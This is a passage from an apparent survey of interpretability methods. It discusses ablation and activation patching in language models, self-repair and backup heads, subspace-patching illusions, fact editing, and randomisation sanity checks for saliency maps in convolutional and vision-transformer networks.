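If the component is h₂, and both units are +1 on prompt 1 and −1 on prompt 0, then Y(1, 1) = 1, Y(1, 0) = −19, Y(0, 1) = −21 and Y(0, 0) = −1. In a run on prompt 1, having h₂ at +1 rather than −1 seems to raise the output by 1 − (−19) = 20. In a run on prompt 0, it seems to lower the output by 20. The interaction is 40, and because the two effects have opposite signs, neither is a contribution of h₂ alone.

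For smooth functions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of how much the component differs between the prompts, how much the rest of the network differs, and how sharply the later layers curve. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear over the relevant range, the same property that protected linear regression from shuffled features. It is also small when the prompts are nearly identical. In GPT-2 small, patching in the two directions ranked attention heads almost identically when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural (correlation 0.996). For indirect-object prompts with entirely different names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A single patch is therefore a reasonable measure only when the prompts are closely matched.

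Zero ablation is good enough when it does little damage. Li and Janson proved that the optimal constant would do no more damage than zero, so the network can do without the component's information on the tested prompts, unless a backup pathway has taken over. A large drop is much less informative, since most of it may be spoofing.

Mean ablation is probably adequate for shortlisting components, since it has a correlation of 0.825 with swaps on the indirect-object task. Zero ablation is a worse choice, with a correlation of 0.590, and saves little effort. Either way, the components at the top of the list are worth testing again with swapped prompts or optimised constants. If an engineer plans to delete a head to make a model faster, the full damage from zero ablation, including the part caused by spoofing, is the right measure because the model will run with that head zeroed.

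The damage from ablating many components at once needs the most careful interpretation, because conflicts among the components don't simply add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with their outputs on a prompt with different names, and the model's preference for the right name fell by 3.68. It fell by about 4.7 when they replaced only the 26 heads in Wang's circuit. Replacing more of the network did less damage, as it did with the two units, possibly because there were no unreplaced heads left to conflict with the replaced ones.

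## Why can an intervention give the right result for the wrong reason?

Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged even though the network normally uses it, because another component takes over. A patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. Choosing a good replacement value does not prevent either problem.

### Lesions and skipped layers

Neuroscientists dealt with these problems long before anyone ablated an artificial network. In a lesion study, they examine what a person or animal can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. The damaged area may have produced the lost ability, or it may have supplied something general that the ability needs, such as attention. They therefore look for a double dissociation. For example, damage to one area impairs speaking but not understanding, and damage to another impairs understanding but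 not speaking. One ability being more fragile than the other can't explain both results.

An intervention that disrupts only one behavior can still mislead researchers about what the damaged component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated a processor from early home computers and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential to only one of three video games. But each transistor performs a simple operation that has nothing to do with the game, so it would be wrong to call one that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor".

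The effect of damage can also depend on how long ago it happened. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) found that temporarily silencing rats' motor cortex disrupted a learned skill, although rats with permanent damage to the same area could still perform it. Suddenly silencing the cortex may disturb other regions that normally receive its input, while permanent damage gives those regions time to adjust. An artificial network with fixed weights cannot recover over days, but its later layers can respond to an ablation within a single run.

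In machine learning, an early warning came from residual networks, convolutional image networks in which each block adds its output to its input. With two blocks, the result is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

Removing f₁ from a two-block residual network leaves x + f₂(x), so f₂ still gets much of its usual input. In an ordinary chain, f₂(f₁(x)), removing f₁ gives f₂ an input unlike any it received in training. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) found in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that removing almost any single block from a trained residual network barely changed its error. Removing a layer from VGG, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance.

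Removing one block from a trained residual network usually does little harm to its accuracy. "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" explains this by counting paths. Each block can be passed through or skipped, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and removing one block leaves half of them. But the count does not prove that the blocks are redundant. If each block refines the result only slightly, removing one does little harm even if no other block can replace it. Both explanations are also possible for transformers, because their layers add their outputs to the residual stream.

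### Two copies of one input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of redundancy. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Ablating either node alone, by fixing it at 0, doesn't change the output, so an experimenter who ablates one node at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Searching for a circuit does not help. With everything outside the proposed circuit fixed at 0, three circuits still give the right output, as the columns for X = 0 and X = 1 show:

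| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A preference for small circuits gives no reason to choose between "A only" and "B only", which are the same size. The network's structure gives no reason either, since exchanging A and B gives the same network. The two circuits give different outputs only when the researcher sets A or B directly. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit "B only" does not contain A and outputs 0.

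Setting A to 1 when X is 0 is the same as patching in A from a run where X is 1. Patching in the other direction, so that A is 0 while X is 1, leaves the output at 1. If the output instead required both A and B to be 1, removing either node would break the network, and patching in only one would not restore the answer. The same components can therefore look essential or dispensable depending on how the network combines them.

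Removing A and B together would also reveal the redundancy, but only someone who already suspected this pair would try it. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. In a large network, two pathways may also back each other up on some inputs but not on others.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Kevin Wang and colleagues found redundancy in GPT-2 small when they studied how it identifies indirect objects. They ablated all three of the main name movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output, and the model's preference for that name fell by only about 5%. Other heads that normally do little of this copying had taken over. They called these heads backup name movers and included eight of them in their circuit.

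*The Hydra Effect* measured such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts about facts. For each layer, the researchers measured the direct effect, meaning how much the layer's own output added to the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, even though this ablation removes the direct effect and can also deprive later layers of information.

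In one experiment, researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then added more to the preferred word's score than it had in the intact model. The other attention layers barely changed. Several later feedforward blocks, which had been lowering the word's score, now lowered it less. The model's developers had trained it without dropout, so it could not have learned to cope with missing parts that way.

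Rather than whole layers on factual prompts, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head raised the correct word's score.

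Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair too, although no attention head or feedforward block comes after them. The cause is a normalisation step that divides the final residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to some smaller S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

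Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Because the score falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5, more than half of the loss seems to have been repaired, even though no other component has behaved differently.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. On the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, S fell on 91% of them when the output was replaced with a value from other text, 99% with the mean, and 100% with zero. Another part of self-repair comes from a small set of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less when it is gone. Neither mechanism is a spare copy of the head, so a small drop after an ablation doesn't show that the component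 is unimportant or that the network contains a backup for it.

This is at most a partial rediscovery. Redundancy was a known problem in lesion studies and in residual image networks, but Wang's team avoided the error because they followed up on their own ablation and found the backup heads.

### Sufficient under patching, unnecessary under ablation

Patching and ablation can disagree about a component even if nothing compensates for its removal. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network in which each component adds a separate amount to a score s, and the sign of s decides the answer. Let cᵢ(A) and cᵢ(B) be the amounts that component i adds on prompts A and B. On prompt B,

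patching component i from A changes s by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B)
ablating component i changes s by −cᵢ(B)

The effect of patching depends on the contrast between the prompts, while the effect of ablation depends on the component's activation on one of them, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

Suppose two components each add 1 to s on prompt A and −½ on prompt B, so that s is 2 on A and −1 on B. Patching one component from A into B changes s to 1 − ½ = ½, which flips the answer. Ablating one component on B leaves s at −½, which does not. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the answer under patching, even though ablation finds neither necessary for the original answer.

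The opposite can also happen. Suppose one component adds −2 on both prompts, and the rest of the network adds 4 on A and 1 on B. The scores are again 2 and −1. Patching the component does nothing because its value is the same on both prompts. Ablating it raises the score on B to 1, which flips the answer.

How much the two measures differ depends on the replacement value. Khemais's ablation removes a contribution completely. If the researcher instead replaces it with its mean over A and B, s changes by (cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B))/2, half the effect of the patch. The constant component then looks unimportant under both methods. But in the example with two equal components, mean ablation raises s only from −1 to −¼, so only the patch flips the answer.

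Khemais suggests that the theorem reproduces the pattern of self-repair without any repair mechanism. The theorem does explain how a component that works under patching can seem dispensable under ablation, but not what Rushing and Nanda measured. In the simplified network, ablating a component changes the score by exactly that component's direct effect, so their measure of self-repair would be zero.

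Khemais studied this disagreement in small trained transformers that look up values in a list, given either a key or a coded version of it. In one network, patching a single feedforward block between the two formats moved the score slightly past its target (a median recovery of 1.04) and changed the answer in 85% of cases. But removing the corresponding directions from the block's weights still left 57% of the answers in the receiving format correct. In real networks, removing one component also changes what the others do, which the theorem doesn't account for. Across 39 combinations of removed components, the larger these changes were, the less accurately the simplified model predicted the answers (rank correlation −0.83).

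### A patch that creates its own pathway

Patching can also succeed at a place that normally has no part in the behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a researcher patches a single direction instead of a whole component. If v is a direction of length 1, patching along v from run A into run B gives

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

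For the patch to work, the activations must differ along v between the two runs, and a change along v must affect the output. If the network uses v, the same part of v meets both conditions. But v can also combine two parts that each meet only one condition: the activations differ along the first part, which has no effect on the output, and never differ along the second, which does have an effect.

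Their example is a network that copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The value h₁ also tracks the input, but it is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The value h₂ is dormant: it is always zero, though the output would change if it were not. Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so their values along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2.
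2. The difference is 4/√2. Multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5.

The patch takes the difference from h₁ and writes it into h₂ without changing h₃. This sets h₂ to 2, which is off-distribution, but the output still looks correct.

Transformers have many activation dimensions that make this possible. Each feedforward block in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, do not affect the block's output. Activations along those dimensions can still differ between prompts.

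Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in the indirect-object task. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 affect, through the residual stream, whether the name movers avoid the first or the second name. The feedforward block of layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers, and Wang's team had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in this block and another in the residual stream after it. They then patched each direction between prompts with the names in opposite order. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the model's preference for the correct name disappeared, and more than 100% means it reversed.

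| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction in the feedforward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feedforward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching a single direction in the feedforward block had a large effect, although patching the entire block did not shift the output as intended. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output also eliminated most of the effect. The residual stream passed both checks. Everything the model computes at that position goes through it, so the real signal cannot bypass the patch.

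The researchers tested the directions on names and sentence templates that were not in the training data, so the result is not simple overfitting. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so a successful patch did not require the block to have learned anything.

### The reply from the developers of the method

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part.

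They support this with the copying network. Everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1), which patches only h₃, is a genuine direction in that network. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By Makelov and colleagues' test, the genuine direction would count as an illusion.

This calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. A patch along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because both reduce to the same direction, (0, 2, 1), in this network. Both fail if the vectors are left short. The test cannot separate the two directions in this example, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is not a general definition of an illusion. Makelov and colleagues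 had also noted that the labels in the example are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. The direction in the feedforward block flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they would interpret this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing any answer. The criticism of the measure is fair, but the example doesn't describe this case well. The model's preference here corresponds on average to odds of about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% on this measure would bring them down to roughly 6 to 1. Several components usually share such a signal, and Makelov and colleagues estimate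 that three contributions of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same figures, with about 70% of swaps succeeding in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward block. They also trained a separate direction in each attention head of layer 8. None of these single-head patches succeeded, but patching a direction across all the heads did. A failed patch of one head therefore doesn't prove that the head plays no part in the signal.

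Both sides conclude that the feedforward block of layer 8 does not normally carry the position of the names. They disagree about whether a successful patch there is an error or a discovery about what the network could do. It is an error if the claim is about how the network normally works, and comparing a patch of the direction with a patch of the whole component is an easy way to catch it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a component might contain two real signals that cancel each other, but Makelov and colleagues think this is probably uncommon. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, was also a co-author of the paper's later conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

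### Finding a fact and editing it

The same problem affects attempts to edit facts in a model. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, their form of patching with noise, to find the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They then changed the weights of a feedforward block in those layers so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that those layers stored the facts.

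Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. When they replaced one fact with another, the size of the tracing effect at a layer did not show which layer was best to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had not located the fact. They also tried several other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The tracing effect was related to success for one of these, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

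The algebra of the edit suggests why. It adds a simple term to the block's weight matrix W, so that for neuron activations x the output becomes

Wx + a(b·x)

The vector b detects the subject, and a pushes the model towards the new answer. This works only if the activations identify the Eiffel Tower and later layers respond to a. The original matrix W need not contain anything about Paris. The vector b can even detect the subject along a direction that W ignores, as the patch in the copying network did with h₁.

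Makelov and colleagues confirmed the connection in GPT-2 XL. They showed that an edit of this kind is often nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction of the neuron activations. They scored the intervention by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. Without the disconnected part of the direction, every score was below 0.001.

None of this proves that causal tracing finds the wrong layers. But tracing tests which activations restore a known answer after noise has disrupted the prompt, while editing tests where a change of weights can impose a new one. A successful edit is therefore not independent evidence that tracing was right. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that making a model refuse a request by changing activations at a layer does not establish that the layer contains the model's refusal mechanism.

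The distinction also matters to someone who only wants to correct a model. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies in which editing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it. For example, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may still give directions to it from a Paris railway station.

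## Do saliency maps describe the network or its input?

Saliency maps describe both the network and its input, and with some popular methods most of what a viewer sees comes from the input. If the saliency map for a photograph of a bird shows the bird's outline, the network may have relied on that outline, or the method may have copied it from the photograph. To find out which, one can keep the photograph and change the network.

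### How the maps are computed

Let S(x) be a network's score for one class on input x. The simplest map is the gradient,

∂S/∂x

which has one entry per pixel. *Gradient times input* multiplies the two entry by entry:

x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x̄, usually a black image, to x:

(x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The averaging deals with saturation. Suppose S equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would reduce the score from 1 to 0. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Integrated gradients multiplies this by the change in x and gives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole score.

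*Guided backpropagation* changes the gradient calculation itself. Software computes gradients backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Most convolutional networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, y). If R is the gradient that arrives at such a unit from the layer above, the unit passes on

- R if y > 0, and otherwise 0, for the ordinary gradient
- R if both y > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise 0, for guided backpropagation.

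Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. For example, let a class score be S = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), with x = (2, 1). The gradient is (1, −1), and both gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline give (2, −1). Guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), which omits the evidence against the class from x₂. On photographs, gradient maps look speckled, while guided maps look like clean line drawings.

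*Grad-CAM* produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, whose channels Aₖ are small images. It weights each channel by its average gradient αₖ and computes max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).

### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. The first, which Heap and colleagues later adapted to SAEs, compares a trained network's map for an image with the map for the same image after randomising the network's weights. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and also one at a time.

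The second test used a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. This network memorised its training images, reaching more than 95% accuracy on them, but could only guess the labels of new ones. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot be explaining how images relate to those labels.

The networks were Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The researchers compared maps by eye and with several similarity measures, including rank correlation of the maps' signed values and of their absolute values.

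| Method | After randomising weights | After training on random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, visible shape remains | Signs change, visible shape remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit |

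Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided one, failed the weight test in the same way as guided backpropagation.

The third row is harder to judge. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception v3, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, argued in 2018 that it passes the test if the signs are kept. The correlations support this, but the bird is still visible in a heatmap of absolute values.

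Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. The guided maps were the most similar to it. The paper also showed why an untrained convolutional network can produce edges. In a network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and sums the results, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights whose neighbouring units are active. In a uniform area, the units around every pixel are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient differs, even if the filter is random.

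### Two models and one map

Multiplying by the input is a second way to copy the image into the map. The table compares two linear models, S = w·x, on the input x = (0, 0, 1, 1), which represents two black pixels and two white ones. For a linear model, the gradient is w and integrated gradients reduces to (x − x̄) ⊙ w. The last column gives the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

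| Map | Model A | Model B | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient (the weights) | (5, −3, 0.2, 0.4) | (−1, 4, 0.3, 0.5) | −0.69 |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.997 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | (−5, 3, 0, 0) | (1, −4, 0, 0) | −0.71 |

The models differ on the first two pixels, but gradient times input is zero there whatever the weights are, because the inputs are zero. Turning the first pixel white raises model A's score from 0.6 to 5.6 and lowers model B's from 0.8 to −0.2, which nobody could predict from the second row.

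The second row is still correct in a narrower sense. Black pixels add nothing to a sum of wᵢxᵢ, so the last two pixels account for this input's entire score compared with an all-black image. The mistake is to take the map as a description of the model. The map also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In the third row, which uses a white baseline, the white pixels get zero and the maps become very different. Handwritten digits on a black background are close to this example, and Adebayo and colleagues found the effect particularly strong on them.

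### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had published a proof a few months earlier that largely explains the failure of guided backpropagation. They considered a network with one convolutional layer, whose score for class k is

Sₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ max(0, wᵢ·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the j-th small patch of the image, wᵢ is the i-th filter, and Vᵢⱼₖ is the weight that connects the resulting unit to class k. All the weights are random with mean zero. For patch j, guided backpropagation computes

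Σᵢ max(0, Vᵢⱼₖ) · [wᵢ·yⱼ > 0] · wᵢ

where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The bracket keeps only the filters that point to the same side as the patch. In every direction other than the patch's own, these filters cancel on average. What remains is a multiple of yⱼ, and since guided backpropagation also removes the negative V's, it is a positive multiple for every patch. Put together, the patches approximately restore the image, for any class k.

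The ordinary gradient uses V itself in place of max(0, V). Half of these weights are negative, so the contributions cancel and leave noise.

The approximation needs a large but realistic number of filters. For filters of 3×3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. They extend the argument to deeper random networks, but it doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, whose filters are not random. The evidence for trained networks comes from experiments. When they computed maps for a different class in a trained VGG-16 that had classified a picture of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly but the guided map stayed almost the same. Other researchers had already reported this insensitivity to the class.

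Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, gave a more general argument about methods that alter the backward calculation. It applies most clearly to some forms of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. One common rule counts only positive contributions:

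Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [aᵢWᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [aₖWₖⱼ]⁺ ) Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, Wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j above it, and [·]⁺ replaces negative values by zero. Each step multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends towards one that gives the same pattern whatever goes in.

A layer with two units is enough to see this. Suppose each step uses the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6):

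| Steps | Starting from unit 1 | Starting from unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

The difference shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size at every step. After four steps it hardly matters which unit the relevance came from, so the later layers, which determine the class, have almost no influence on the map. Ordinary gradients also involve negative weights and need not converge this way.

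### When similar maps are correct

The randomisation test assumes that a trained network and a random one should have different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit and a random one will too. Their maps can therefore be similar even if the method works perfectly.

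In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose to average over tasks:

Σₜ [map(x; Mₜ) − map(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network and P(t | x) is the probability that image x belongs to task t. The original test included only natural tasks, in which the labelled object is usually the only one in the picture.

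They then built tasks for which the correct map was known. In one, each picture joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the first kind of object. They fine-tuned a convolutional network on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. For the random network, the maps marked both halves. For the fine-tuned network, both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked the espresso. Both methods also gave correct and distinct maps when digits appeared next to geometric shapes and the network had to identify either the digit or the shape.

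So guided backpropagation maps do depend on training, which is consistent with the proof by Nie and colleagues because that proof covers random weights. The evidence is limited to simple tasks and example pictures, and in ordinary photographs a viewer still can't tell whether the outline of the bird comes from the network. But this evidence undermines the original ranking, in which the gradient passed and guided backpropagation failed.

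Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurement. Several of them had developed LRP, which tends to do badly on the test. One common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. The lower the similarity after randomisation, the better the method scores. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives about 0.5, and a covariance of zero gives 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would have a covariance near zero and get an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks are themselves noisy, so part of their good result may come from noise.

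Their other objection is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower, still trained part and g is the randomised part. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of grass, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a correct map leaves the grass blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of equal size, and its random weights give it a positive total contribution, then by their theorem the other group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of only about 3%. In networks with skip connections, even the output can stay similar. After they randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed, as it should.

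These objections apply most strongly to partial randomisation. Randomising the entire network leaves no trained φ, and Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided maps did not change even then. But the architecture and the image are still the same, and the problem with noise remains.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with another, in which they replaced the 30 regions that a map scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and LRP did clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which reversed the ranking by randomisation. This result supports guided backpropagation less than it seems to, because blurring changes edges and textures much more than uniform areas, so a map that only marked edges would probably do well too. When Hooker and colleagues retrained networks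 after deleting pixels, guided backpropagation was no better than choosing pixels at random. Binder and colleagues accept that blurred images are partly implausible inputs. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Text classifiers and vision transformers

Results on images don't necessarily hold for text. Multiplying a saliency map by the input blanks out black pixels, which have the value zero, but it can't blank out part of a sentence, because word vectors have few zeros. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the randomisation tests on image and text classifiers in 2021. According to Binder and colleagues' summary of the result, the same method can perform very differently when the model and the task change.

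Zafar and colleagues, also in 2021, compared transformer text classifiers that differed only in the random seed used for training. The classifiers perform about equally well, so one would expect similar maps, but the words ranked most important often differed. Either the classifiers rely on different words or the maps are unstable, and one cannot tell which from this comparison alone. A change in the map is therefore not always evidence that the map describes the network.

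Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. By 2026 several groups had run randomisation tests on these models.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, gave new random weights to ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change in the saliency map as one minus the absolute correlation. The images were photographs of cats and dogs.

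| Method | ResNet-50, trained from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ViT-B/16, pretrained | ViT-L/16, pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The two vision transformers (ViT) are within the range of the convolutional networks, and pretraining made more difference to ResNet-50 than the change of architecture did. But ten layers are a different share of each network, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Cedro and Chlebus also ran the opposite test, shuffling the pixels and keeping the network. On both transformers, the Grad-CAM map changed by a distance that rounds to zero. The map may therefore ignore the input as well, which would make it useless, but the distance also depends on the size of the map's values, which may have been small.

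*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared the backward calculations as well as the maps. It treats a backward rule as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels, and measures the distance between two networks' distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no path in common. As the researchers randomised ViT-B/16, this distance rose to about the level found between two entirely random networks. Yet with every layer randomised, the map from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of all the methods tested. The calculation had changed almost completely, but much of that change disappeared when the paths were summed into one number per pixel. Since no trained layer was left, the remaining similarity must come from the image, the architecture or the method.

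The choice of similarity measure matters even more in *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026), which tested a very small vision transformer, with about 250,000 weights, trained on medical images. Each map scored 196 patches. The table compares maps before and after full randomisation. The last column gives the share of the top 10% of patches that stayed in the top 10%, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

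| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| The network's built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

The two rollout methods combine attention weights across layers, and RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. RISE fails completely when its maps are compared by cosine similarity, because the map seems unchanged, but passes when they are compared by their top patches, which overlap no more than chance would predict.

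The reason is that the values in these maps are all positive and nearly equal. If two maps have the same average, and their patches vary around it independently with a standard deviation of s times the average, their cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + s²)

A similarity of 0.999 corresponds to s ≈ 0.03. The patches differ from the average by only about 3%, so the cosine mostly measures the shared average. A heatmap usually stretches its colours over the available range, so a viewer would see the 3% differences but not the average they share.

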